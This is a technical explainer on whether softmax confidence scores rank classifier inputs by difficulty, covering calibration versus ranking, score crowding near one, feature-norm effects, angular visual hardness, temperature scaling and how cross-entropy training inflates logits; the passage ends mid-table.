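# Softmax confidence as a measure of example difficulty: why scores crowd near one and how well they rank hard and easy inputs

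## Confidence, difficulty and what it means to rank inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural-network classifiers usually give each class a probability, and people often use the largest probability to judge how hard the input was, so a photograph that scores 0.99 counts as easy and one that scores 0.45 counts as hard. Testing this interpretation requires a standard for "hard", since an image that is hard for a network may be easy for people. How the score fails also matters, because some failures do much less harm than others.

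### From an input to a probability

The network first turns the input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that forms its internal representation just before the last layer. The last layer holds one weight vector for each class. Multiplying the feature vector by a class's weight vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that class's logit, an unnormalised score that can take any value. Most networks also add a constant to each logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum:

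pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its softmax probability.

Suppose a toy network has three classes, cat, dog and truck, with weight vectors (2, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). For a photograph whose feature vector is (2, 1), the logits are 5, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 1.0, which sum to 169.5, so the probabilities are 0.876 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for truck. The probabilities would sum to one even if the photograph showed something outside the three classes, such as a teapot. A longer feature vector pointing the same way would raise the cat probability further, as *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains.

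The largest probability, 0.876, is the top-class confidence, which can be computed without knowing what the photograph shows. True-class confidence is the probability of the correct label, so computing it requires knowing that label. If the photograph shows a cat, both are 0.876. If it shows a dog, top-class confidence is still 0.876, but true-class confidence is 0.118. In that case the photograph looks easy by top-class confidence and hard by true-class confidence, which happens whenever a network is confidently wrong.

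*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) plots top-class and true-class confidence for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The top-class confidences of right and wrong predictions overlapped considerably, while the true-class confidences hardly overlapped. Part of that separation is built in, because the label that defines an error also enters the true-class score. A true-class confidence above one half guarantees a right prediction, because no other class can score higher. With K classes, a value below 1/K guarantees a wrong one, because some other class must score higher. True-class confidence can't be computed for a new, unlabelled photograph, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it.

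During training the labels are available, and the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of true-class confidence. The dog mistaken for a cat has a loss of 2.13, against 0.13 for the cat. Ranking examples by loss, as *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) does with one of its scores, therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by true-class confidence. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared difficulty measures from 29 language models and found that measures that take the correct answer into account tended to conflict with those that don't.

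### Why people use confidence as a difficulty score

The network already computes top-class confidence for every input, whereas asking people or running many other models takes extra money and time. There is also a theoretical argument for using it. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) recall an old result that top-class confidence would be the best possible score for deciding which predictions to withhold if the softmax probabilities equalled the real chances of each class given the input. Trained networks do not necessarily meet that condition.

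Four techniques use the confidence score. Curriculum learning trains a network on easy examples before hard ones. In *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) sorted their training images by a classifier's confidence instead of grading them by hand. In self-training, a classifier labels new examples for its own further training, and the survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes the common rule of labelling only those with the highest confidence. Active learning asks human annotators to label the examples that the current model finds hardest, often those with the lowest confidence. A classifier that can abstain withholds its least confident predictions and passes those inputs on, for instance to a human specialist.

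A curriculum requires the score to rank examples by some general standard of difficulty, with the hardest last, whereas abstention only requires one model's own mistakes to rank lowest.

### Hard for whom

Difficulty depends on who faces the task, as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) puts it. Researchers have checked confidence against four standards.

Human agreement is the share of people who give an input its most popular label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small. People rarely disagree about large, sharp photographs, and fifty matching answers provide little information. *Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) uses a related measure, human selection frequency, as a stand-in for human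 difficulty. It is the share of annotators who choose an image as an example of its labelled class.

Human error and response time measure failure and effort more directly. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues showed people 4,771 photographs at exposures from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds and asked them to pick the object from 50 names. They defined an image's difficulty as the shortest exposure at which half of the viewers got it right. *How hard can it be?* (2017) timed people as they decided whether a given kind of object was present in an image. Response time and agreement between people overlap only partly. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three annotators made each of 2,100 scoring decisions about educational conversations. They were unanimous on 90% of them, but response times still showed differences in deliberation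 among the unanimous decisions.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the proportion of a reference set of language models that answer it wrongly. The set excludes the model whose confidence is being tested, so that its own mistakes don't affect the difficulty score. The score still depends on which other models are in the set. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which takes its difficulty from the error rate of a nationwide cohort of people, objects to a similar standard, disagreement among models, because defining difficulty that way makes it impossible to ask whether models fail where people fail. The objection is sound for that question but has less force when the aim is to predict which problems other models will get wrong.

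The narrowest standard is whether this model got this input wrong. That can differ in either direction from how often other models fail the input. Bao and colleagues report that only one in eight of their reference models failed a problem that gives √(x+2) = 2 and asks for (x+2)². Qwen3-8B answered it wrongly, but then chose the right option on all seven rewordings. It also correctly answered another problem that three quarters of the reference models failed. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares only questions that equal numbers of other models had solved, and its confidence estimate still ranks right answers above wrong ones well above chance. A score can therefore be good at predicting a model's own failures without simply measuring general difficulty.

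The same image can be hard by one standard and easy by another. One ambiguous image, from Pearce and colleagues, shows a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. People disagree about it and probably hesitate, so it is hard if difficulty is measured by human agreement or response time. Human error is an awkward measure here, because if the official label is 1, everyone who answered 7 counts as wrong even though they saw the digit clearly. If most networks also favour 1, the digit is easy when difficulty is measured by how many models get it wrong. Such cases are plausible, because Peterson and colleagues found that conventionally trained networks do not reproduce the human spread of answers, even when their top label matches people's.

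An image of a familiar object at an odd angle is clear but unusual. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested such images, rendered without a background, by offering two possible names for each object. People with unlimited time chose correctly 98.9% of the time, while the best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1%, against 50% for guessing. Nearly half of the rotated images had been picked because another network failed on them, which biases the comparison against networks. On the rest, the best network reached 82% and people were still close to perfect. These images are therefore easy if difficulty is measured by human agreement or by human error without time pressure, but hard if it is measured by failures across these networks. Human accuracy also depended on viewing time, falling to roughly the networks'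 level when the image appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. The images were not hard for every model, since Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both images and text, scored 97.7%.

How difficult people find an image is also an average across individuals. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (2023) reports that confidence varied widely from person to person on almost every image it examined.

### Calibration and ranking

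Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed accuracy. When a calibrated classifier makes predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% of them are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

Ranking concerns only the order of the scores. Suppose a network classifies five images, and a panel of people has labelled the same five.

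| Image | Top-class confidence | Human agreement | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.96 | right |
| B | 0.96 | 1.00 | wrong |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | right |
| D | 0.70 | 0.88 | right |
| E | 0.60 | 0.52 | wrong |

Spearman correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same items, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. By confidence, images A to E rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, where 1 is the highest. By human agreement, they rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. With n items and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80. Against a measure of difficulty, where high means hard, the same match would give −0.80. Two reasonable measures of difficulty can agree only moderately. Bao and colleagues compared failure across eight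 language models with human-derived difficulty on two sets of mathematics problems and found correlations of 0.35 and 0.54.

Error-ranking AUROC uses the last column of the table. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Three correct predictions and two wrong ones make six pairs. A has higher confidence than both B and E, while C and D have higher confidence than E but lower than B. Four of the six pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both misranked pairs involve image B, which the network gets wrong with 0.96 confidence although everyone on the panel agrees about it. That high confidence matches the panel's agreement reasonably well, but it makes the error harder to find by looking for low confidence.

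A model can be well calibrated but rank its predictions poorly, and vice versa. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because a constant score cannot separate right predictions from wrong ones. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.4, but its AUROC is a perfect 1, and an investor who acted only on the 0.6 predictions would never lose. Overconfidence, the standard complaint against softmax scores, is a calibration problem and does not by itself show that the scores rank inputs badly.

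### Three faults to keep apart

The mildest fault is that the values crowd near one. Suppose the network had given the five images 0.9999, 0.9996, 0.9990, 0.997 and 0.996. The order has not changed, so the Spearman correlation is still 0.80 and the AUROC still 0.67. But anything that uses the values themselves works less well. A threshold of 0.95 now accepts every prediction, and the average confidence is 0.998 while the accuracy is 60%.

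Rounding can also erase the order of inputs. If software rounds the original scores to one decimal place, A and B both become 1.0, and no later processing of the rounded scores can separate them. AUROC falls to 0.58. The correlation with human agreement rises to 0.87, because the panel had ranked B above A and rounding removed that disagreement. Galil and colleagues warn against counting ties as correct ranking, since a constant score would then get credit for every pair.

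The remaining fault is wrong order, where the scores differ but the harder input has the higher one. Extra decimal places do not fix this, and neither does any rescaling that keeps the order. Crowding and ties are visible from the scores alone, without labels or annotators, but an order is wrong only relative to some standard of difficulty. Image B is ranked almost correctly if the standard is human agreement, but it is badly misplaced if the standard is whether the model misclassifies it.

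## The arithmetic of softmax scores near one

Scores crowd near one because of the shape of the softmax function. In exact arithmetic, this crowding never changes which of two inputs ranks higher. The ranking can still mislead, because confidence depends on the length of the feature vector and the overall scale of the logits, as well as on how closely the input matches one class rather than another.

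### From margin to confidence

Top-class confidence depends on the logits through a single number. Let z₁ be the largest logit, and let the sums below run over all the other classes. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z₁) gives

p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + Σ exp(zⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = z₁ − log Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the margin m is the top logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) defines the margin for the correct class instead, so the same formula gives true-class confidence. In the earlier example with logits 5, 3 and 0, the exponentials of 3 and 0 sum to 21.1, whose log is 3.05. The margin is therefore 1.95, and 1/(1 + exp(−1.95)) is 0.876, as before.

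With two classes, the margin is the gap between the logits. Each additional class lowers it. If ten other classes all have logits 2 below the top logit, the margin is 2 − log 10 = −0.30 and the confidence is only 0.425. The margin is lowest when all K logits are equal, which gives a confidence of 1/K and a margin of −log(K − 1), or about −6.9 with 1,000 classes.

The slope of confidence against margin is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and then falls away quickly.

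| Margin | Top-class confidence | Distance below one | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |

Increasing the margin from 2 to 3 raises confidence by 0.072, while increasing it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.00003. When confidence is near one, each extra unit of margin divides its distance from one by about 2.7.

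Confidence always rises with the margin, though the slope is tiny at a margin of 20. Inverting the formula gives m = log(p/(1 − p)). The five crowded scores from the previous section (0.9999, 0.9996, 0.9990, 0.997 and 0.996) correspond to margins of 9.2, 7.8, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.5, which are well spread and in the same order. Recovering the margins this way requires enough decimal places, and ordinary software eventually rounds very high scores to exactly 1.

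### What crowding damages

Average confidence is a poor summary of how far a set of images lies from the decision boundary. Take one pair of images with margins of 10 and 10, and another with margins of 2 and 20. The second pair has the higher average margin, 11 against 10, but the lower average confidence, 0.940 against 0.99995. Above a margin of about 5, a larger margin barely raises an image's confidence, so the average depends mostly on the few low-margin images. This is appropriate for a calibrated classifier, because its average confidence predicts the share of right answers.

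Fixed thresholds fail too, as the cut-off of 0.95 did in the previous section. Scores of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to margins of 2.9, 4.6 and 6.9, so once nearly every image has a margin above 7, even a threshold of 0.999 accepts nearly all of them. A rule such as "accept the most confident 80%" uses only the order of the scores, so it works as well as it did before.

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) give a real pair of this kind in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, a study of classifiers that return sets of candidate labels. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, gave one image a confidence of 1.0 and ranked its correct label first, and gave another a confidence of 0.998 but ranked its correct label 27th. The misclassified image does have the lower score, though the paper presents the two scores as practically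 indistinguishable and any ordinary threshold would accept both images. Its margin is about 6.2, and the other image's must be higher.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues instead use negative energy, the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits, which was 32.49 and 14.08 for the two images. When confidence is close to one, negative energy nearly equals the top logit. It can't be calculated from the softmax probabilities, because adding 10 to every logit raises negative energy by 10 but leaves every probability unchanged.

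Linear (Pearson) correlation also depends on the values. Suppose some measure of easiness rises linearly with the margin, and four images have the margins in the table above. The linear correlation between easiness and margin is 1, but between easiness and confidence it is only 0.64, because three of the four confidences are nearly equal. Spearman correlation is 1 in both cases because it uses only the order, and error-ranking AUROC doesn't change for the same reason. Crowding alone may therefore explain a weak linear correlation between confidence and some standard of difficulty, but it can't explain a weak Spearman correlation.

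### Length and angle

One such explanation lies in what makes up a logit. Leaving aside any added constant, the logit of class i is the product of two vectors, and geometry splits such a product into three factors:

zᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θᵢ

Here ‖wᵢ‖ is the length, or norm, of the weight vector for class i, ‖x‖ is the norm of the feature vector, and θᵢ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the earlier example, the feature vector (2, 1) and the cat vector point the same way and both have length 2.24, so the cat logit is 2.24 × 2.24 × 1 = 5. The dog vector has length 1.41 and is 18 degrees from the feature vector, so the dog logit is 1.41 × 2.24 × 0.95 = 3.

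The feature norm multiplies every logit of an input by the same amount. It has no influence on which class wins, but it does affect how decisively the winner appears to win. The effect is clearest with two classes whose weight vectors have equal length. The margin is then the shared scale (weight norm times feature norm) multiplied by the gap between the two cosines:

m = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × (cos θ₁ − cos θ₂)

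The decision boundary is where the cosine gap is zero. For example, one input might have a cosine gap of 0.4 at scale 10, and another a gap of 0.2 at scale 30.

| Input | Cosine gap | Scale | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Second | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 0.998 |

The second input is closer to the boundary in angle, but it has the higher confidence and so looks easier. Its confidence exceeds the first input's once its scale passes 20. Recalculating from the confidences cannot undo this reversal, because the margins are in the same order as the confidences.

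*Angular Visual Hardness* gives a more extreme example, in which the feature vector lies 42.1 degrees from one class vector and 47.9 degrees from the other, a cosine gap of 0.07. Lengthening the feature vector so that the scale rises from 10 to 100 raises the nearer class's confidence from 0.67 to 0.999, although the angles stay the same. If the correct class is the farther one, the same change drives its confidence towards zero.

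Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prove that for any number of classes, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 keeps the predicted class and never lowers its softmax score. This amplification can hide differences between inputs. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a confidence of 1.0 both to an image like those it was trained on and to an unfamiliar image from another source. When they trained the network with the length of the logit vector held constant, the scores were 0.66 and 0.14, respectively. This is only one pair of images, and because the second pair of scores comes from a differently trained network, we can't use it to tell which image the first network scored higher before rounding.

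Length matters in practice because it varies between images and because training tends to increase it.

### Brightening one image

Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, changed the scale by altering the input. They took one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, multiplied all its pixel values by a constant, and ran each version through VGG-16, a standard image classifier.

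| Pixel values | Confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.7 | 0.879 | 1.98 |
| × 1 | 0.925 | 2.51 |
| × 1.3 | 0.969 | 3.43 |

Their explanation is that each layer of the network responds in proportion to its input, so a brighter image produces larger logits, and larger logits produce higher confidence. The link between logits and confidence is a proven lemma, but the proportional response holds only for networks whose layers add no constants, and most networks do add them. The results show that the proportionality was inexact. If the logits had been multiplied by exactly 0.7, the margin could have been at most 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76 and the confidence at most 0.853, but the darkened image had a confidence of 0.879.

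A single image proves that confidence can change by nine percentage points while the object in the picture stays the same, but it can't establish how often this happens, how large the typical change is, or whether some images lose confidence when brightened. The lemma from Subramanya and colleagues compares an input with a scaled copy of itself, not with a different photograph, so it does not support their conclusion that an input with a large norm always gets higher confidence than one with a small norm.

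The demonstration also does not show that the ranking of images gets worse. If every photograph in a collection became brighter by the same factor, their order might hardly change. The darkened version may also be harder for people, since multiplying pixel values by 0.7 reduces contrast as well as brightness, and *Angular Visual Hardness* uses reduced contrast as one of its proxies for human difficulty. A more direct test of ranking would take many images of varying brightness and compare their order before and after equalizing the brightness.

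### A score that uses only angles

Angular visual hardness, or AVH, removes the feature norm altogether. It is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of the correct class, divided by the sum of the angles to all the class vectors:

AVH = θ(correct class) / Σ θᵢ

A low AVH means that the angle between the input and its own class vector is small relative to its angles to the other class vectors, which counts as easy. In the toy network with weight vectors (2, 1) for cat, (1, 1) for dog and (−1, 2) for truck, a photograph of a cat with feature vector (1, 0) lies 26.6 degrees from the cat vector, 45 degrees from the dog vector and 116.6 degrees from the truck vector. The angles sum to 188.1 degrees, so the photograph's AVH is 26.6/188.1 = 0.141.

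| Feature vector | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Cat confidence | AVH, if the photograph shows a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 1, −1 | 0.705 | 0.141 |
| (3, 0) | 6, 3, −3 | 0.952 | 0.141 |

Tripling the feature vector raises confidence from 0.705 to 0.952 and leaves AVH where it was.

Like true-class confidence, AVH requires the correct label. For unlabelled images, *Angular Visual Hardness* defines a related score for each class. It subtracts the angle to that class from 180 degrees, then divides the result by the sum of these differences over all classes. For the photograph above, the scores are 0.44 for cat, 0.38 for dog and 0.18 for truck, which are much closer together than the softmax scores.

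AVH also leaves out the lengths of the weight vectors, so it can rate an example as easy when the network misclassifies it. Suppose a photograph of a dog has feature vector (1, 1). This points exactly along the dog weight vector, so the photograph's AVH is zero and it counts as the easiest possible dog. But the cat weight vector is longer, so the cat logit is 3 while the dog logit is 2, and the network classifies the photograph as a cat with a confidence of 0.665. AVH and the network's decisions agree fully only when all the weight vectors have the same length and the last layer adds no constants. The two-class argument in the paper assumes equal lengths.

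### Whether length carries information

Dropping the feature norm helps only if the norm carries no information about difficulty. If easier images tend to have longer feature vectors, AVH discards a useful signal. The two-class reversal above would then be justified, because the second input's longer feature vector would be a reason to think it easier.

The evidence in *Angular Visual Hardness* on whether feature norm tracks difficulty is mixed. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the Spearman correlation between feature norm and human selection frequency was 0.0017, which is practically zero. However, that test rescaled the norms within each class, so it could not detect differences between classes. In two older designs, AlexNet and VGG, images that annotators chose less often had visibly different average norms from those they chose more often. The paper suggests that designs with shortcut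 connections between layers, such as ResNet, tend to even out the norms. In an appendix example, small deliberate changes to one image push it from one class to another. Its feature vector first shrinks towards zero and then turns, which the paper takes as a sign that both norm and angle matter to hardness.

Work on self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, gives stronger evidence that an embedding's length, or norm, is informative. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) finds that the norm tracks both how accurately a sample is classified and how far people agree about the image in the CIFAR-10 judgements that Peterson and colleagues collected. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports a similar pattern on ImageNet, where photographs of ferrets look less ambiguous as the norm rises and accuracy is higher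 among images with larger norms.

The same paper used small norms to detect unfamiliar images. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.95 for galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans, and 0.99 for photographs reduced to an 8 × 8 grid of blocks. Small norms did not reveal mild blur or changes in contrast, because the network had learned to ignore them during training. The norm therefore reflects only some kinds of difficulty in that network.

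Some face recognition training methods use the feature norm as a guide to how difficult a sample is. *FunFace* (2026) compared norms with three estimates of how useful a face image is for identifying someone. The norm is known to correlate with visual quality, but faces with high norms varied widely in usefulness.

These findings may not hold for a classifier trained with softmax. Training with the usual loss favors longer feature vectors on images that the network already classifies correctly, and training without labels does not have this effect in the same form. Still, the assumption behind AVH is clearly false for some networks, and for others it is supported by only a few tests. We therefore need measurements to determine whether angle or confidence ranks images better.

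### Rescaling all the logits together

So far each input has had its own scale. With more than two classes, multiplying the logits of every input by the same number can also change which of two inputs has the higher softmax score. With two classes the order stays the same, because every margin grows in proportion.

Suppose input A's top class is 2 logits above one other class, and the remaining classes have logits too low to matter. Input B's top class is 6 logits above each of 100 other classes.

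| | Margin | Confidence | Margin, logits doubled | Confidence, logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 0.881 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Input B | 6 − log 100 = 1.39 | 0.801 | 12 − log 100 = 7.39 | 0.999 |

Doubling the logits doubles the gaps between them, but the log 100 term, which reflects the number of competing classes, stays the same. B's large gap therefore matters more relative to its number of competing classes. Multiplying the logits by anything above 1.15 is enough to change the order.

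Temperature scaling, the most popular way to correct overconfidence, divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that it never changes the order of the classes within one input, so the network's answers stay the same. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) points out that it can still change the order between different inputs. Adjusting the finished confidence scores instead keeps that order, as long as higher scores always stay higher.

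*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of how much the order can change. At a temperature of 1, three images have these probabilities over four classes: A has 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05; B has 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20; C has 0.30, 0.38, 0.26 and 0.06. The column for a temperature of 0.1 extends the paper's example using the same formula.

| Image | T = 3 | T = 1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.1 |
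|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.328 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.765 |
| B | 0.296 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.997 |
| C | 0.299 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.896 |
| Order | A, C, B | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, C, A |

At very high temperatures, confidence ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit, and at very low temperatures, by the gap between the top two logits. As the temperature falls, image A drops from first to last because its top logit is well above the average but close to the runner-up. Image B rises from last to first because its three rivals are level with one another, each half as likely as the leader. Both criteria are reasonable measures of how clear an input is, and a temperature of 1 is a compromise between them that there is no particular reason to prefer.

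In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give a three-class example in which raising the temperature to 3 reverses the order of two inputs' scores, from 0.576 and 0.512 to 0.411 and 0.428. They argue that such swaps are rare because the two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. But the order stays reversed beyond the temperature where the scores cross, so the number of swaps depends on how many pairs cross anywhere between 1 and the temperature in use. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 support the claim better, since temperature scaling improved calibration in three networks but hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

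### When labels are nearly unanimous

Scores that crowd near one may not need correcting. On many datasets, almost everyone agrees on the label of almost every image. The true probability of the correct class is then close to one for those images, and a perfect classifier's scores would crowd there too.

The ideal classifier here is the Bayes-optimal one, whose logits *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) defines as the logs of the true class probabilities. If 999 people in 1,000 would call a photograph a cat, its cat probability is 0.999 and its margin is 6.9. If everyone would, the probability is 1 and the margin is infinite. Mattei and Loureiro reach a matching result for temperature scaling. When a classifier makes no mistakes on the examples used to choose the temperature, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction fully certain. They note that if the image always determines the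 label, the original classifier was underconfident. They consider it more realistic that the set of examples was too small to contain a mistake, in which case the adjustment makes overconfidence worse.

The argument is sound, and it means that crowding near one does not by itself prove a defect. But it defends the scores only as probabilities, which leave out much of what people mean by difficulty. A familiar object at an odd angle may take viewers longer to recognise, but if they all settle on the same name, its class probability is 1. The scores also leave out rarity, because they describe how likely each label is given the image, not how often such images occur. A perfect classifier would give the same score to an ordinary photograph of a cat and to the only photograph of a cat in a diving helmet, if nobody doubted either label. Those scores would be correct, but they could not rank the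 two images by effort or rarity.

The defence also applies only to a perfect classifier. If labels are unanimous, a classifier that is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 0.99 is overconfident, and the agreement among people makes its errors harder to attribute to ambiguous examples. Comparing average confidence with accuracy is a simple way to tell justified high confidence from overconfidence.

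Finding out whether the labels really are unanimous is harder. Most datasets give each image a single label, and Peterson and colleagues observe that training on the consensus answer is the best choice only if every other class has a true probability of zero. Even the roughly 51 judgements per image in the CIFAR-10 collection can't separate a true probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999, because an image that 1% of people would label differently still receives 51 matching answers about 60% of the time. At a margin of 20, softmax implies one error in about 485 million similar cases, which no realistic test set could check.

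For a whole dataset, researchers can estimate the Bayes error, the error rate that even a perfect classifier would have. With two classes, it is the smaller class probability averaged over all images. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it from labels that record uncertainty, without training a classifier. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) notes that the true value is unknown for any real dataset, so researchers have to validate estimators on artificial data or through substitutes such as deliberately corrupted labels. A low estimate would support high confidence on average, but it would not show which images should get 0.99 and which should get 0.9999.

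## How training pushes confidence towards one

Ordinary training labels give one class a probability of exactly one, so they don't indicate whether an image should get a confidence of 0.99 or 0.9999. Finite logits can't produce a probability of exactly one, so the usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

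### Why a correct answer is not enough

The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of its true-class confidence p. Barron and colleagues write it in terms of m, the margin of the correct class:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

slope of the loss = −1 / (1 + exp(m)) = −(1 − p)

The loss always falls as the margin grows, because its slope with respect to the margin is negative at every finite value. The size of the slope is one minus the confidence, so the push towards a larger margin weakens quickly as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

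The gradient for each logit is the softmax probability minus the label's value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. In the toy example, a cat photograph with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck has gradients of −0.124, 0.118 and 0.006. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the cat logit and lowers the other two, dog much more than truck.

A network can also lower the loss by multiplying all its logits by the same positive number, which leaves its answers unchanged. Doubling the logits in the example to 10, 6 and 0 lowers the loss if the class with the largest logit is correct and raises it otherwise.

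| Correct label | Loss | Loss, logits doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 2.13 | 4.02 |

Mistakes on the training set limit the scale of the logits. Suppose a two-class network gives ten examples the same confidence and gets nine right. Its total loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2 between the two logits. With 99 right out of 100, the best confidence is 0.99 and the best margin is 4.6. With no mistakes, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Wei and colleagues attribute overconfidence to this effect, because once most training examples are right, longer logit vectors lower the loss without improving accuracy.

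### Growth without limit in linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this incentive leads for a linear classifier, which has a single layer of weights applied directly to the input. They assumed that the training data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. With two classes, no penalty on the weights and a small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

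w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its direction places the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Since log t has no upper limit, the weight vector grows without limit while its direction approaches that of ŵ. The paper proves a matching result for softmax with more than two classes.

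The margin m grows logarithmically because the slope of the loss shrinks as m increases. At large margins the slope is close to exp(−m), so m grows at a rate proportional to exp(−m), which gives log t plus a constant. Raising the margin from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5 did. The direction of the weights settles because the examples with the smallest margins have by far the largest slopes, so they supply almost all of the gradient late in training. The error in the direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t while the loss shrinks as 1/t, so the boundary can keep improving long after the loss looks negligible.

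Once the direction of the weights has settled, further growth in their size scales all the logits by the same factor, which pushes the confidence scores closer to one. With two classes, this leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, but with more classes the order of some inputs can change.

### What carries over to deep networks

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies exactly to a deep network only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer, the loss goes to zero, and the network's internal units have stopped switching on and off. Ordinary training changes every layer at once, so for most networks the theorem was only an analogy.

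Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved part of the analogy in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*. Their theorem covers deep networks, including ones with shortcut connections, in which multiplying all the weights by a number a multiplies the output by roughly a to some power M. The weights again grow without limit while their direction settles. Their length grows only as the M-th root of log t, but the output depends on the M-th power of that length, so the logits still grow roughly as log t. The proof assumes two classes, an exponential loss, no weight penalty and a training loss that is already very small. It does not cover Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step. In a small example from Soudry and colleagues, Adam settled on a different direction.

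Experiments show similar growth outside these conditions. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a constant step size and no weight penalty.

| Epoch | Norm of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
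| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

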